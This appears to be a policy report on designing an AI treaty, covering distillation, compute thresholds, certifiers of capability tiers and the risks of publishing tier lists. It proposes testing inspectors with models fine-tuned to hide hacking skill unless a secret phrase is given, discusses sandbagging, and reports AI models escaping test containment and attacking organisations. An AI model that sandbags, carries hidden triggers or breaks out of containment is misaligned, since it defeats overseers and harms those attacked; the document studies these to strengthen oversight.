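American companies and officials spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a week, White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that the company had targeted Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026).

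On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The agencies called distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, CyberScoop reports. Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to a story on the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

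China's Commerce Ministry rejected the claim about Kimi K3 and argued that distillation is widespread in both China and the United States, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*. After the September advisory, a foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance (The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

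The companies' figures are decent evidence that somebody collected answers on a huge scale, though the companies have a commercial interest. The figures don't show how much the student models learned. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about China's AI sector as a whole. It is hard to tell, for example, how much Kimi K3 learned from Fable 5. Fable 5 was released on 9 June and Kimi K3 on 16 July, but American export controls kept Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks in between, so Moonshot had under three weeks of ordinary public access to it. That was long enough to collect a lot of answers for fine-tuning, but probably too short for Fable 5 to account for most of what Kimi K3 can do.

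The newsletter Interconnects argues that the focus on distillation overlooks other ways for followers to keep up with leading companies. For instance, leading American companies pay very large sums for new training tasks and datasets, and their followers buy the same material later for much less. If so, a treaty that stopped all unauthorised distillation would slow the development of low-compute models but not prevent it.

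### Whether the teacher's compute should count

Epoch AI notes that people usually count only the compute used to train the student model, which makes distilled models look remarkably efficient. A treaty could add the teacher's compute to the student's total. The security start-up's model in the earlier example took 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and learned partly from a stronger model. If that teacher had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the total would be about 3.05 × 10²⁶, above all the usual thresholds.

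EU law only partly accounts for the teacher's compute. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes the generation of synthetic data in training compute, so it covers the operations a teacher performs while writing answers. Those operations add almost nothing to the total. Writing a token takes about two operations per active weight, so R1 would need around 3 × 10²⁰ operations to write 4 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of what its own training took. The recital does not mention the teacher's training. The European Commission's rule that later changes count as work on the same model does not obviously extend to a different model that another company trained earlier.

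Counting all of the teacher model's training compute would instead put too many models over the threshold. It would include a tiny model that a university fine-tuned on a thousand chatbot answers. Strictly speaking, it would also include almost any model trained on recent web pages, since many of them contain AI-written text. Developers often could not calculate the total, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use.

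It would be simpler to leave the compute total unchanged and require developers to declare separately whether they deliberately trained on outputs from a model in a listed tier, and on how many tokens. If the number were large, the new model would have to be tested. The treaty could also require developers of listed models to look for bulk collection of their models' outputs and report it to inspectors. Anthropic and OpenAI already report such collection publicly, at their own discretion. Mandatory reports would be one of the few ways to learn about a small model before it is finished. They would not work for listed models with public weights, because another developer can run those models privately to collect outputs.

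### More computing time at use

A developer can also improve a model's results without changing its training by letting it work longer on each problem. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 do this, though they need some extra training to do it well. Epoch AI estimates that the early reasoning models gained as much on tests such as GPQA and MATH as they would have from about ten times more training compute. On some benchmarks, that was as big an improvement as the Transformer, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

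To prevent this, a treaty would need an extremely low limit on the compute used to run models. A model with 37 billion active weights needs only about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations to write 100 million tokens, the budget for one attempt at the simulated corporate attack described earlier. A thousand attempts would take less than 10²² operations.

Longer runs are also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone cut the cost of running a model at a given level of quality by a factor of about three each year. GLM 5.3 built its Firefox attacks for about $1,000 each, working from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. If the estimate holds for hacking, the same attack would cost around $110 in two years, before any savings on hardware.

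Extra time probably helps most when a model can check its own work. A hacking model can run its attack and try again if it fails. A model that writes a laboratory protocol gets no such feedback unless somebody runs the experiment, so using extra time to get around a compute list seems more worrying for cyber attacks than for biology.

### Covering small models and finding them

This supports listing models by capability, at least for coverage, because a capability tier applies to a distilled model trained in 13 hours as well as to one trained with 10²⁶ operations.

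But a rule that covers a model does not help inspectors find it. Large training runs need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity. Training a distilled model takes no more than 16 H100s, and MIRI doubts that governments can reliably monitor clusters that small. Running the finished model takes even less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the best models within a year.

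Inspectors could monitor the sites where people share models. They could run quick tests on every new model posted there that scores above a certain mark, and full tests on the few that look dangerous. This would find models whose developers want attention, including most of the strong open ones, but not a model that a criminal group or an intelligence service keeps to itself. Such a model would be legal under a compute list. Under a capability list, a state that tolerated it would be in breach, so inspectors who got a tip from a whistleblower would have grounds to act.

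Testing a model after its weights are published also comes too late, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. The treaty would therefore have to require tests before publication, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. Small developers would resent this requirement, and some would ignore it.

### How much warning the leading models give

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that new dangers should still appear first in the largest models, which gives governments some time to prepare before smaller models pose the same dangers.

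The evidence largely supports them. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, according to Epoch AI. The gap is longer for hacking, where Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open-weight model, GLM 5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models. Distillation also tends to keep student models behind their teachers, since it passes on abilities that already exist. Partly for this reason, Lifland and colleagues expect that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil from.

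The lead could grow. Epoch AI thinks new American data centres may widen the compute gap over the next two or three years, and leading companies could keep their best models private or offer them only to selected customers. The lead could also shrink if states made the leading companies stop at some capability level, because the compute needed to reach that level would keep falling for everyone else.

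The warning is also less reliable for specialised models. A protein-design tool may be the first model to reach a dangerous ability, before any chatbot does, and may need very little compute to do so.

When a leading model first enters a strict tier, the treaty body could notify every member state and tell them to plan for a downloadable model with the same ability within about six months. That is long enough to fix many software flaws but a short time to develop, test and produce a vaccine.

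## Who would certify a model's tier

A warning that a model has entered a strict tier helps only if governments believe the certifier. A good certifier has full access to the model, the skill to draw out its best performance, and nothing to gain from the result. Countries that distrust each other must also accept its findings. No existing body meets all of these conditions.

### Developers and private auditors

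The developer knows its model best but has the most to lose from a strict tier. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, still starts from the developer's account. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies can check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach but concludes that California needs to strengthen the organisations that check companies' claims. A treaty could also start from declarations, as the CWC does, but someone other than the developer would have to test at least some of the models.

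Private evaluators could certify a model's tier. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft US federal bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department, examine developers periodically, and report any imminent risk of a listed kind within 72 hours of finishing an examination. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But a developer that chooses its own evaluator can still replace a strict one the following year. A treaty body could prevent this by assigning evaluators and paying them from a common fund.

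The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. This threshold would also be a poor rule for a tier list, because auditors would have to predict harm as well as test what the model can do.

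Somebody also has to check the auditors. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works in forestry, where more than forty organisations certify wood under one international standard and a single accreditation body oversees them all. AI could have a similar arrangement, but China would probably not accept an American auditor's verdict on an American model, however well accredited the auditor was.

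### Governments as examiners

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from American legislators, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The proposed MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Neither was law in early December 2026. The policy paper behind the proposed American hazard scale also recommended resident examiners. An examiner who works in the building can see models before release and watch how staff run the tests. This would solve much of the access problem, but only for the examiner's own government.

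Several governments already have institutes that test models. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the simulated corporate attack that Anterola and colleagues used for their cyber level. However, a parliamentary committee found gaps in the British government's powers to demand access. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. China's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, began in 2025 as a coalition of existing research bodies. American and Chinese testers answer to governments that want their domestic companies to win. Britain has less at stake, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

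The European Commission has stronger legal powers over foreign developers than any of these institutes. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it appoint independent experts and demand access to a model through an interface or to its source code.

The European Commission's first big inquiries concern the containment of AI models. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. It was still assessing their replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said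 formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

The Act exempts research, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A treaty should avoid this dispute by stating that its duties apply from the start of training.

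### The institutes' network and the Paris Call

The institutes' international network, NAAIMES, can pool its members' expertise, and its joint exercises show that the members can work together. But China is not a member, and the network has no power to make anyone hand over a model.

Leaders and companies gave the network some political support by signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signers to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and recognises that NAAIMES can help make results comparable. The signers also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold benchmarking tools and test results.

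The promise of outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could therefore refuse almost any test it doesn't already allow. The declaration sets no tiers or shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

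The Dutch government's copy lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, while Stanciuc counted six the day after the signing. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed.

| Certifier | Competence | Access to models | Independence | Acceptable to rival states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | High | Full | None | No |
| Private auditor | Varies | Whatever the contract or law allows | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Unlikely |
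| National institute or regulator | High in a few countries | Mostly voluntary in Britain and the United States, legal powers in the EU | Independent of the company but not of the government | Only alongside others |
| NAAIMES | High when members pool staff | Whatever its members have | Better than one institute | Not to China at present |
| New treaty secretariat | Low at first | Whatever the treaty grants | Potentially high | Probably, if rivals share control |

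A new secretariat would struggle to hire the experts it needs because AI companies pay them far more, even though it seems the best option in theory. The OPCW avoids a similar problem by relying on national laboratories for most of its expertise and testing those laboratories regularly.

### How the OPCW certifies laboratories

A laboratory that wants to analyse real samples for the OPCW needs an accredited quality system and good marks in regular proficiency tests. For these tests, another laboratory prepares samples by adding chemicals to materials such as soil. Each sample comes with a blank, which is similar material with nothing added, and a control that contains other chemicals (Bekiroğlu Ataş, 2024, *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory*). Participants have 15 days to identify the chemicals in the samples, one or two of which are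 often missing from the standard databases.

| Grade | Result |
|---|---|
| A | Finds every added chemical |
| B | Misses one |
| C | Finds more than half |
| D | Finds fewer than half |
| F | Reports a chemical that isn't there, or files no report |

To designate a laboratory, the OPCW requires three As, or two As and a B, on its three most recent tests. A laboratory can therefore miss only one chemical in three tests. A Turkish laboratory run by Bekiroğlu Ataş had to find 22 chemicals in the three tests before its designation in 2024. If a laboratory had a 90% chance of finding each of 22 chemicals, independently of the others, it would have about a 34% chance of meeting that standard (0.9²² + 22 × 0.1 × 0.9²¹). At 99%, its chance would be 98%.

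In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples, in 24 countries, according to its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). The United States, China and Russia each had two and Iran had one. Four laboratories were temporarily suspended, so they could not receive real samples. The published grades suggest that these were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, each of which had a laboratory that scored a C in 2025. It is hard to call the system a tool of the West, because the Chinese, Russian and Iranian laboratories scored only As from 2023 to 2025, while Britain's and one of the two American laboratories each got a B.

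Separate rules cover blood and other biomedical samples. Under the OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2015), a laboratory loses its designation if it reports a chemical that isn't in the sample, colludes with others or falsifies results. The OPCW also sends control samples along with real ones, and a laboratory that gets a control wrong loses its designation too.

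According to the OPCW, its inspectors divide each sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state, use two on site and keep five in case they need outside analysis, which at least two laboratories must carry out. The organisation does not reveal which laboratories took part in a case (OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*), which makes it harder for governments to pressure them.

### Reference models

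A treaty body could test AI institutes in a similar way by sending them models whose abilities it already knows. This is harder than preparing a soil sample, because nobody can add a measured amount of hacking skill to a model. But the treaty body could take a model with an ability that several institutes have already measured, and hide that ability.

To check whether an institute can find hidden abilities, testers might take an open model that completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks and fine-tune a copy to fail them unless the instructions contain a secret phrase. They would give the institute only the altered copy. If the institute reported a score of 5%, it would have fallen for a trick that a dishonest developer might use. A score near 40% would show that it could find hidden abilities.

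| Chemical test | AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Sample with added chemicals | Model with a known ability that fine-tuning has hidden |
| Blank | Small model that almost certainly lacks the ability |
| Control | Unaltered model with a published score, to check the test set-up |
| All chemicals found | Every model placed in the right tier, with scores inside an agreed margin |

A control would probably have caught the length limit that ruined DeepSeek-R1's score in the JRC's table. The grading might need to differ from the OPCW's, though. The OPCW punishes false alarms most severely, presumably because one could lead to a false accusation of chemical warfare. In an AI treaty, missing a Tier 1 model could be at least as harmful as a false alarm, so an institute should probably lose its status for either.

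Reference models would be older and weaker than the models institutes had to judge, and skill at judging one generation may not carry over to the next. The treaty body also couldn't safely send copies of a Tier 1 model around the world, so institutes would have to take that part of the test at a secure site.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would have an international body certify countries and leave the companies to national regulators. Their International AI Organization would check whether each country had adopted the agreed rules and could enforce them. The International Civil Aviation Organization already audits national aviation regulators in this way and publishes the results. The United States can bar a country's airlines if it judges the country's regulator inadequate.

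Members would enforce the AI rules through trade by refusing goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop selling AI chips to those countries. A country might have to adopt these restrictions itself to be certified. Punishment would then be the default, and governments would need political effort to avoid it. Trager and colleagues admit that this stronger version might collapse if a major market left.

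This arrangement keeps company secrets within each country, since some states may use inspections to learn how rivals build their models. Small countries also wouldn't have to pay for a full regulator, because the international body could monitor companies for them on request. Trager and colleagues' example rules would require licenses for training runs above a compute threshold, but national regulators could just as well assign capability tiers.

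This arrangement could fail if a regulator does its job well in general but is lenient with its national champion. Aviation auditors can look at a regulator's record across many aircraft and airlines, but a country may have only two or three leading AI companies, and one lenient decision could let the most dangerous model through. Other countries also seem unlikely to refuse all goods made with American AI. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for those most advanced in nuclear technology. That would encourage the United States and China to join, but they would then help judge themselves.

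An audit of the regulator should include retests of individual models. Institutes from other countries could retest every model near the top of the scale and a random sample of the rest.

### Secrets and military models

Sending model weights to five institutes, as the OPCW might send out five portions of a sample, would be too risky. If each institute had a 2% chance of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 10% (1 − 0.98⁵). The testers should instead test the model where it is kept, but they also have to keep their questions secret from the developer.

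Chemical inspectors bring their own approved equipment, which the host country may examine on arrival. AI testers could also bring sealed computers that both sides had checked, connect them to the developer's machines and leave with only the scores and an agreed set of transcripts. The developer's machines would have to process the test questions, so both sides would need to check that nothing was recording the questions. This seems feasible for hacking tests, but rival governments have not worked out how to do it.

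The treaty body could handle the most sensitive biology tests the way the IAEA handles intelligence from member states. Trager and colleagues describe how the agency limits this intelligence to a few staff, who sign nondisclosure agreements, and lets governments brief its director privately. A state could also recommend a test without explaining why it matters, though the researchers expect this to persuade fewer people.

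Military models would be even harder to certify. Trager and colleagues leave them out of their proposal because they expect military agreements to be slower and more difficult. If a treaty also left them out, a government could escape a strict tier by moving a civilian model to its defence ministry. The treaty could at least require notice of such a transfer and keep the model in its last tested tier. If a model were trained in secret from the start, other states might learn only how many chips a military site had. The CWC covers military laboratories as well as civilian ones, but a state loses little by showing inspectors a small stock of nerve agent for testing gas masks. Showing inspectors its best hacking model could reveal which systems the state can break into.

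### One disputed tier

Suppose a treaty places a model in Tier 2 for cyber attack if it completes a 32-step simulated attack in at least 20% of attempts. Testers must keep raising the token budget until extra tokens stop helping. A developer decides that 10 million tokens are enough, and the case then goes as follows:

| Day | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer | Declares Tier 3 after 2 successes in 60 attempts (3%) |
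| 15 | Home country's institute | Gets 3 of 60 (5%) with the same budget and confirms Tier 3 |
| 25 | Rival government | Challenges the tier because similar models improve with up to 100 million tokens |
| 26 | Treaty body | Orders the developer to guard the weights as if the model were in Tier 2, and draws two institutes by lot from other countries |
| 45 | The two institutes | One gets 4 of 60 (7%) with 10 million tokens, the other 21 of 60 (35%) with 100 million |
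| 60 | A third institute | Gets 19 of 60 (32%) with 100 million tokens |
| 65 | Treaty body | Places the model in Tier 2 |
| 79 | Home country | Appeals on the developer's behalf |
| 100 | Appeal panel | Upholds Tier 2 |

The first two institutes disagreed because they used different token budgets, as the transcripts would quickly show. The two tests at 100 million tokens gave a combined 40 successes in 120 attempts, and the 95% interval for the success rate, about 25% to 42%, is entirely above the line. Such disagreements would be fairly common. If two institutes each independently misplaced one model in ten, they would disagree about 18% of the time, so the treaty should provide for a third institute.

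On appeal, the developer argues that a fault in the test network gave the model a password it should have had to find. The panel reads the transcripts and removes three successful attempts. That leaves 37 successes in 117, or 32%, and the lower end of the confidence interval is still about 24%. The panel should be able to correct such errors, but if it could change the definition of Tier 2, every appeal would become a new treaty negotiation. States could let the developer request another review after six months if it had new evidence, as the EU does.

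The weights would stay under guard throughout. If the home country refused to enforce the decision, the other members could resort to trade restrictions.

A hundred days is quick for a treaty, but the developer may have a stronger model ready by then. The treaty should provisionally place any successor in at least the same tier as the disputed model. Otherwise a developer could make each decision obsolete by releasing a new version first.

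## Whether a public list would bring prestige and speed up the race

After a treaty body assigns a model to a tier, it has to decide who may know the result. A public list would let outsiders check whether inspectors treat every country alike. But a top-tier listing would also officially confirm that a model is among the most powerful in the world, and companies and governments might compete for that status. Rivals could use the list to work out how far behind they were, then cut corners on safety to catch up.

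For released models, much of this information is already public. Anyone can check Epoch AI's index to see which company is ahead. A list would reveal more about models that companies have trained but not released, which Bello (2026) points out are often the most capable ones in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*. If a treaty applied from the first day of training, inspectors would know about such models long before rivals normally would.

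### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show how this knowledge could be dangerous. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

score = capability − safety

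The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its enmity towards that rival, so losing is as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. Under the formulas, if each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a limit of 1.

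Suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.6 and 1.4. With private information, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and wins with a 20% chance of disaster. With public information, it sees that its rival is only 0.2 behind and cuts its safety level to 0.2. Its score is then 1.4, which the rival could match only by dropping every precaution. The leader still wins, but with an 80% chance of disaster. If the rival's capability were only 0.4, publishing both figures would instead reduce the risk, because the leader would see that it was 1.2 ahead and could win with complete safety.

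These are the average chances of disaster over all possible pairs of capabilities:

| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Publishing capabilities raises the risk in the first case and lowers it in the second, where the teams are less hostile to each other and cutting corners matters more relative to skill. In both cases the risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capabilities, but a treaty could hardly bring that about, since developers test their own models.

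A list of tiers would reveal less than exact scores, but it can still reveal that a race is close. Suppose a single line at 1 divides the capability scale in the first case, and the list shows both teams above it. Each team then knows that the gap is less than 1. The average gap would be about a third, which is half the average for two teams drawn from the whole scale.

### What later models change

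Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

Here the lead is the difference between the two states' scores, and m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 95% if m is 30. For two fairly bitter rivals, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. In a less decisive race, a state gains little by cutting safety, even against a close rival.

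It isn't clear how decisive the AI race is. Leading companies overtake each other every few months, so a small lead in ordinary model releases doesn't seem to bring much lasting advantage. A race to automate AI research could be more decisive if the winner's lead kept growing. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect races to be more decisive when progress is predictable, and forecasts of AI progress have been improving.

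Knowing that a rival is far ahead may not calm a race either. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier model by Stafford and others, a larger gap between rivals was safer when enmity was low but more dangerous when it was high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

Rivals also need some information before they can agree to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) presents a model in which companies facing a high enough risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals did. When they cannot see clearly whether others have stopped, they try to outlast each other instead. Inspectors could confirm whether companies have stopped without publishing a ranking.

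Both problems arose during the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A verified public count might have prevented the scare. But the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so most of its build-up came after it knew it was ahead.

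By contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 publicly and accurately showed what the Soviet Union could do. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he now made it urgent, and an American satellite was in orbit four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do little to test it.

An error in a public AI list could also cause a scare. In 2024, according to Bello, researchers at Fudan University in China found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a red line for copying themselves. The Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. If a treaty body had published the first result, governments might have hurried to match an ability the models didn't have.

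### Why a bomb brings prestige and nerve gas does not

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) argues that some states want nuclear weapons for the same reason they want a national airline or an Olympic team: they think a modern state should have them. His main example is France, which began secret weapons research in December 1954, before the Suez crisis that supposedly convinced its leaders they needed a bomb. West Germany, Italy, Sweden and several other European countries faced a similar Soviet threat but did not build nuclear weapons. President Charles de Gaulle saw the bomb as a symbol of French independence.

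Sagan thinks the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) changed what brought states prestige. In the 1960s they gained standing by joining "the nuclear club", but by the 1990s they gained it by belonging to the treaty. Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, is his example of the later pattern.

Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, replies that such choices still depend on security. Ukraine insisted on security assurances in an international document before it disarmed, and India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and North Korea all put security ahead of the norm. But Farago accepts that France saw the bomb as a mark of high status. Prestige therefore seems to be a real motive, but usually not the main one. Governments already have strong economic and military reasons to want powerful AI, and the prestige of being listed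 would probably add only a little.

Nobody gains standing by having a chemical in Schedule 1 of the CWC. In *The World's Red Line* (Price, 2013), the political scientist Richard Price notes that the chemical attack in Syria that year moved the United States and others to action when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. Treaties helped create this stigma. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* quotes Price's view that moral condemnation of gas "coalesced around articles of international law" that ban it. Sagan adds that armies also had practical reasons to avoid gas, since they feared retaliation in kind and military leaders thought other weapons worked better.

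The CWC bans chemical weapons for every member, while the NPT recognises five states as nuclear powers. The CWC's schedules list substances such as sarin without naming a country or company, whereas an AI list would name a company's product.

A top AI tier would have more in common with nuclear weapons than with nerve gas, since its models would be rare, hard to build and very useful. If the treaty let only the United States and China run Tier 1 models, it would also make running them an official privilege. Separate hazard lists should bring less prestige than a general scale, because it is much harder for a company to boast about a model that helps amateurs make pathogens than about the world's most capable model.

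### How companies and governments present powerful AI

Hacking ability is easier to boast about. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes how Anthropic combined its April warning about Mythos Preview with summaries of the model's benchmark results. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Soon afterwards, OpenAI expanded its own programme for trusted cybersecurity users, though Ding cautions that it is impossible to tell from public records whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

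The evidence is clearer that companies react to news of each other's progress. OpenAI says it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. If a rumour can redirect research that quickly, an official notice that a rival's unreleased model had entered Tier 1 probably could too.

Strict obligations would make a listing less attractive to companies. The June export controls implied that Anthropic's new models were unusually powerful, but they also took the models offline. A company gains little from a listing if it can't sell the product. Such obligations would deter governments less, because a government may want a Tier 1 model for its own use.

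In autumn 2026 the US government promoted a grander name for AI. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that agencies mostly comply but still use both terms, and that California ordered its own agencies to keep the old one. The State Department told diplomats who deal with international organisations to use the new term, according to *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* (ABC News, 2026). The US Treasury wanted foreign partners to adopt it too (B.T., *USA vil have internationale partnere til at bruge ordet superintelligens*, 2026). In October the International Monetary Fund's steering committee settled on the term "advanced intelligence technologies".

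The order defines the new term as everything that US law already calls artificial intelligence, so a simple spam filter could qualify. Bello objects that the word can then no longer mark the point at which more capable systems need closer checks. If a treaty called its top tier "superintelligence", most researchers and the US government would understand the term differently. The strictest tier would also have a name that a president considers a compliment. It would be safer to number the tiers and make clear through the duties in the text which one is strictest.

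### Reputation as a check on hidden ability

Prestige could also help inspectors. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect it to discourage sandbagging, because a developer that makes its model do badly on well-known benchmarks also makes it look worse to customers. A developer that puts little effort into the test would have the same problem.

The argument that a public list would bring prestige and speed up the race is a good one for general benchmarks, which developers already use to advertise their models, but much weaker for hazard tests. Few customers choose a model for its score on virology questions, so a company could publish an excellent maths score while hiding what the model can do with pathogens. Concern for reputation also doesn't discourage a laboratory from hiding the abilities of a model it never plans to sell.

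The same pressure can inflate scores, since developers can tune models to popular tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues would therefore forbid developers from raising or lowering a score by training on the test questions. An inflated score may put a harmless model under restrictions, and it may also alarm rivals, as Khrushchev's boasts did.

Making the whole list confidential would remove any incentive to be honest that comes from reputation. It seems best to leave general scores public and keep only the detailed hazard results confidential.

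### What to publish, and when

Ding's model compares public and confidential reporting. In it, a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous ability may warn people who can defend against it. A rival that sees the warning may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. In Ding's example, when only public warnings are available, the rival speeds up after 61% of them. When a confidential channel is also available, the rival speeds up after 8% of public warnings, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much.

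Those warnings are voluntary, and advanced laboratories often stay silent because they have more to lose. A treaty would make reporting compulsory, so a warning would be stronger evidence that the laboratory is ahead. With Ding's numbers, the rival would then speed up after every warning. The example assumes that 20% of evaluations find a hazard and that, in those cases, speeding up adds 4 percentage points to the accident risk while a public warning removes 3. It assumes a confidential report removes only 2 because it reaches fewer defenders.

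| Compulsory reporting | Change in overall accident risk | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.6% |
| Public | 0.2 × (4 − 3) = +0.2 points | 3.8% |
| Confidential | 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4 points | 3.2% |

The inputs are invented, and public reporting would do better if each warning removed more than 6 points. A reduction that large is most plausible for software flaws that thousands of organisations have to fix themselves.

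More seriously, Ding's confidential channel works only if the rival can't see it. Under a treaty, the rival's government is a member and could pass the news to its own companies. The secretariat would therefore have to keep some entries from member states too, and tell them only that a model has reached a certain tier and that its developer is meeting its duties. A call from Finland and Norway, which Bello says has signatories from 29 countries, proposes an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A notice to states could describe the hazard without naming the company, but so few companies work at the frontier that people would often guess which one it was.

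The greatest harm from secrecy would be to public trust. A confidential list would invite the same suspicion as the White House's secret testing framework, and a leak could make an ordinary listing look like a cover-up. The secretariat could limit the damage by publishing the tier descriptions, the number of models in each tier, and how often it overruled a developer, but citizens would still have to trust inspectors whose work they couldn't check.

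Delaying publication would have fewer drawbacks than keeping the list secret. Six months is close to the current gap between the leading models and their followers, so by then the news would give rivals less reason to rush. The public could eventually check every decision, but too late to influence it. A delay would also be hard to defend once people were using the model, so the treaty should require a model's tier to be published on release or after six months, whichever comes first.

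A treaty could also publish each model's duties without ranking the models. The list would be alphabetical and omit scores, and an entry might require the developer to guard the weights and admit only vetted users. People could see whether a company was complying. They could also work out a model's tier from its duties, but not whether it had barely qualified or far exceeded the threshold. Outside experts could not check whether the model belonged in that tier, so the secretariat should let some of them see the test results under a duty of confidentiality.
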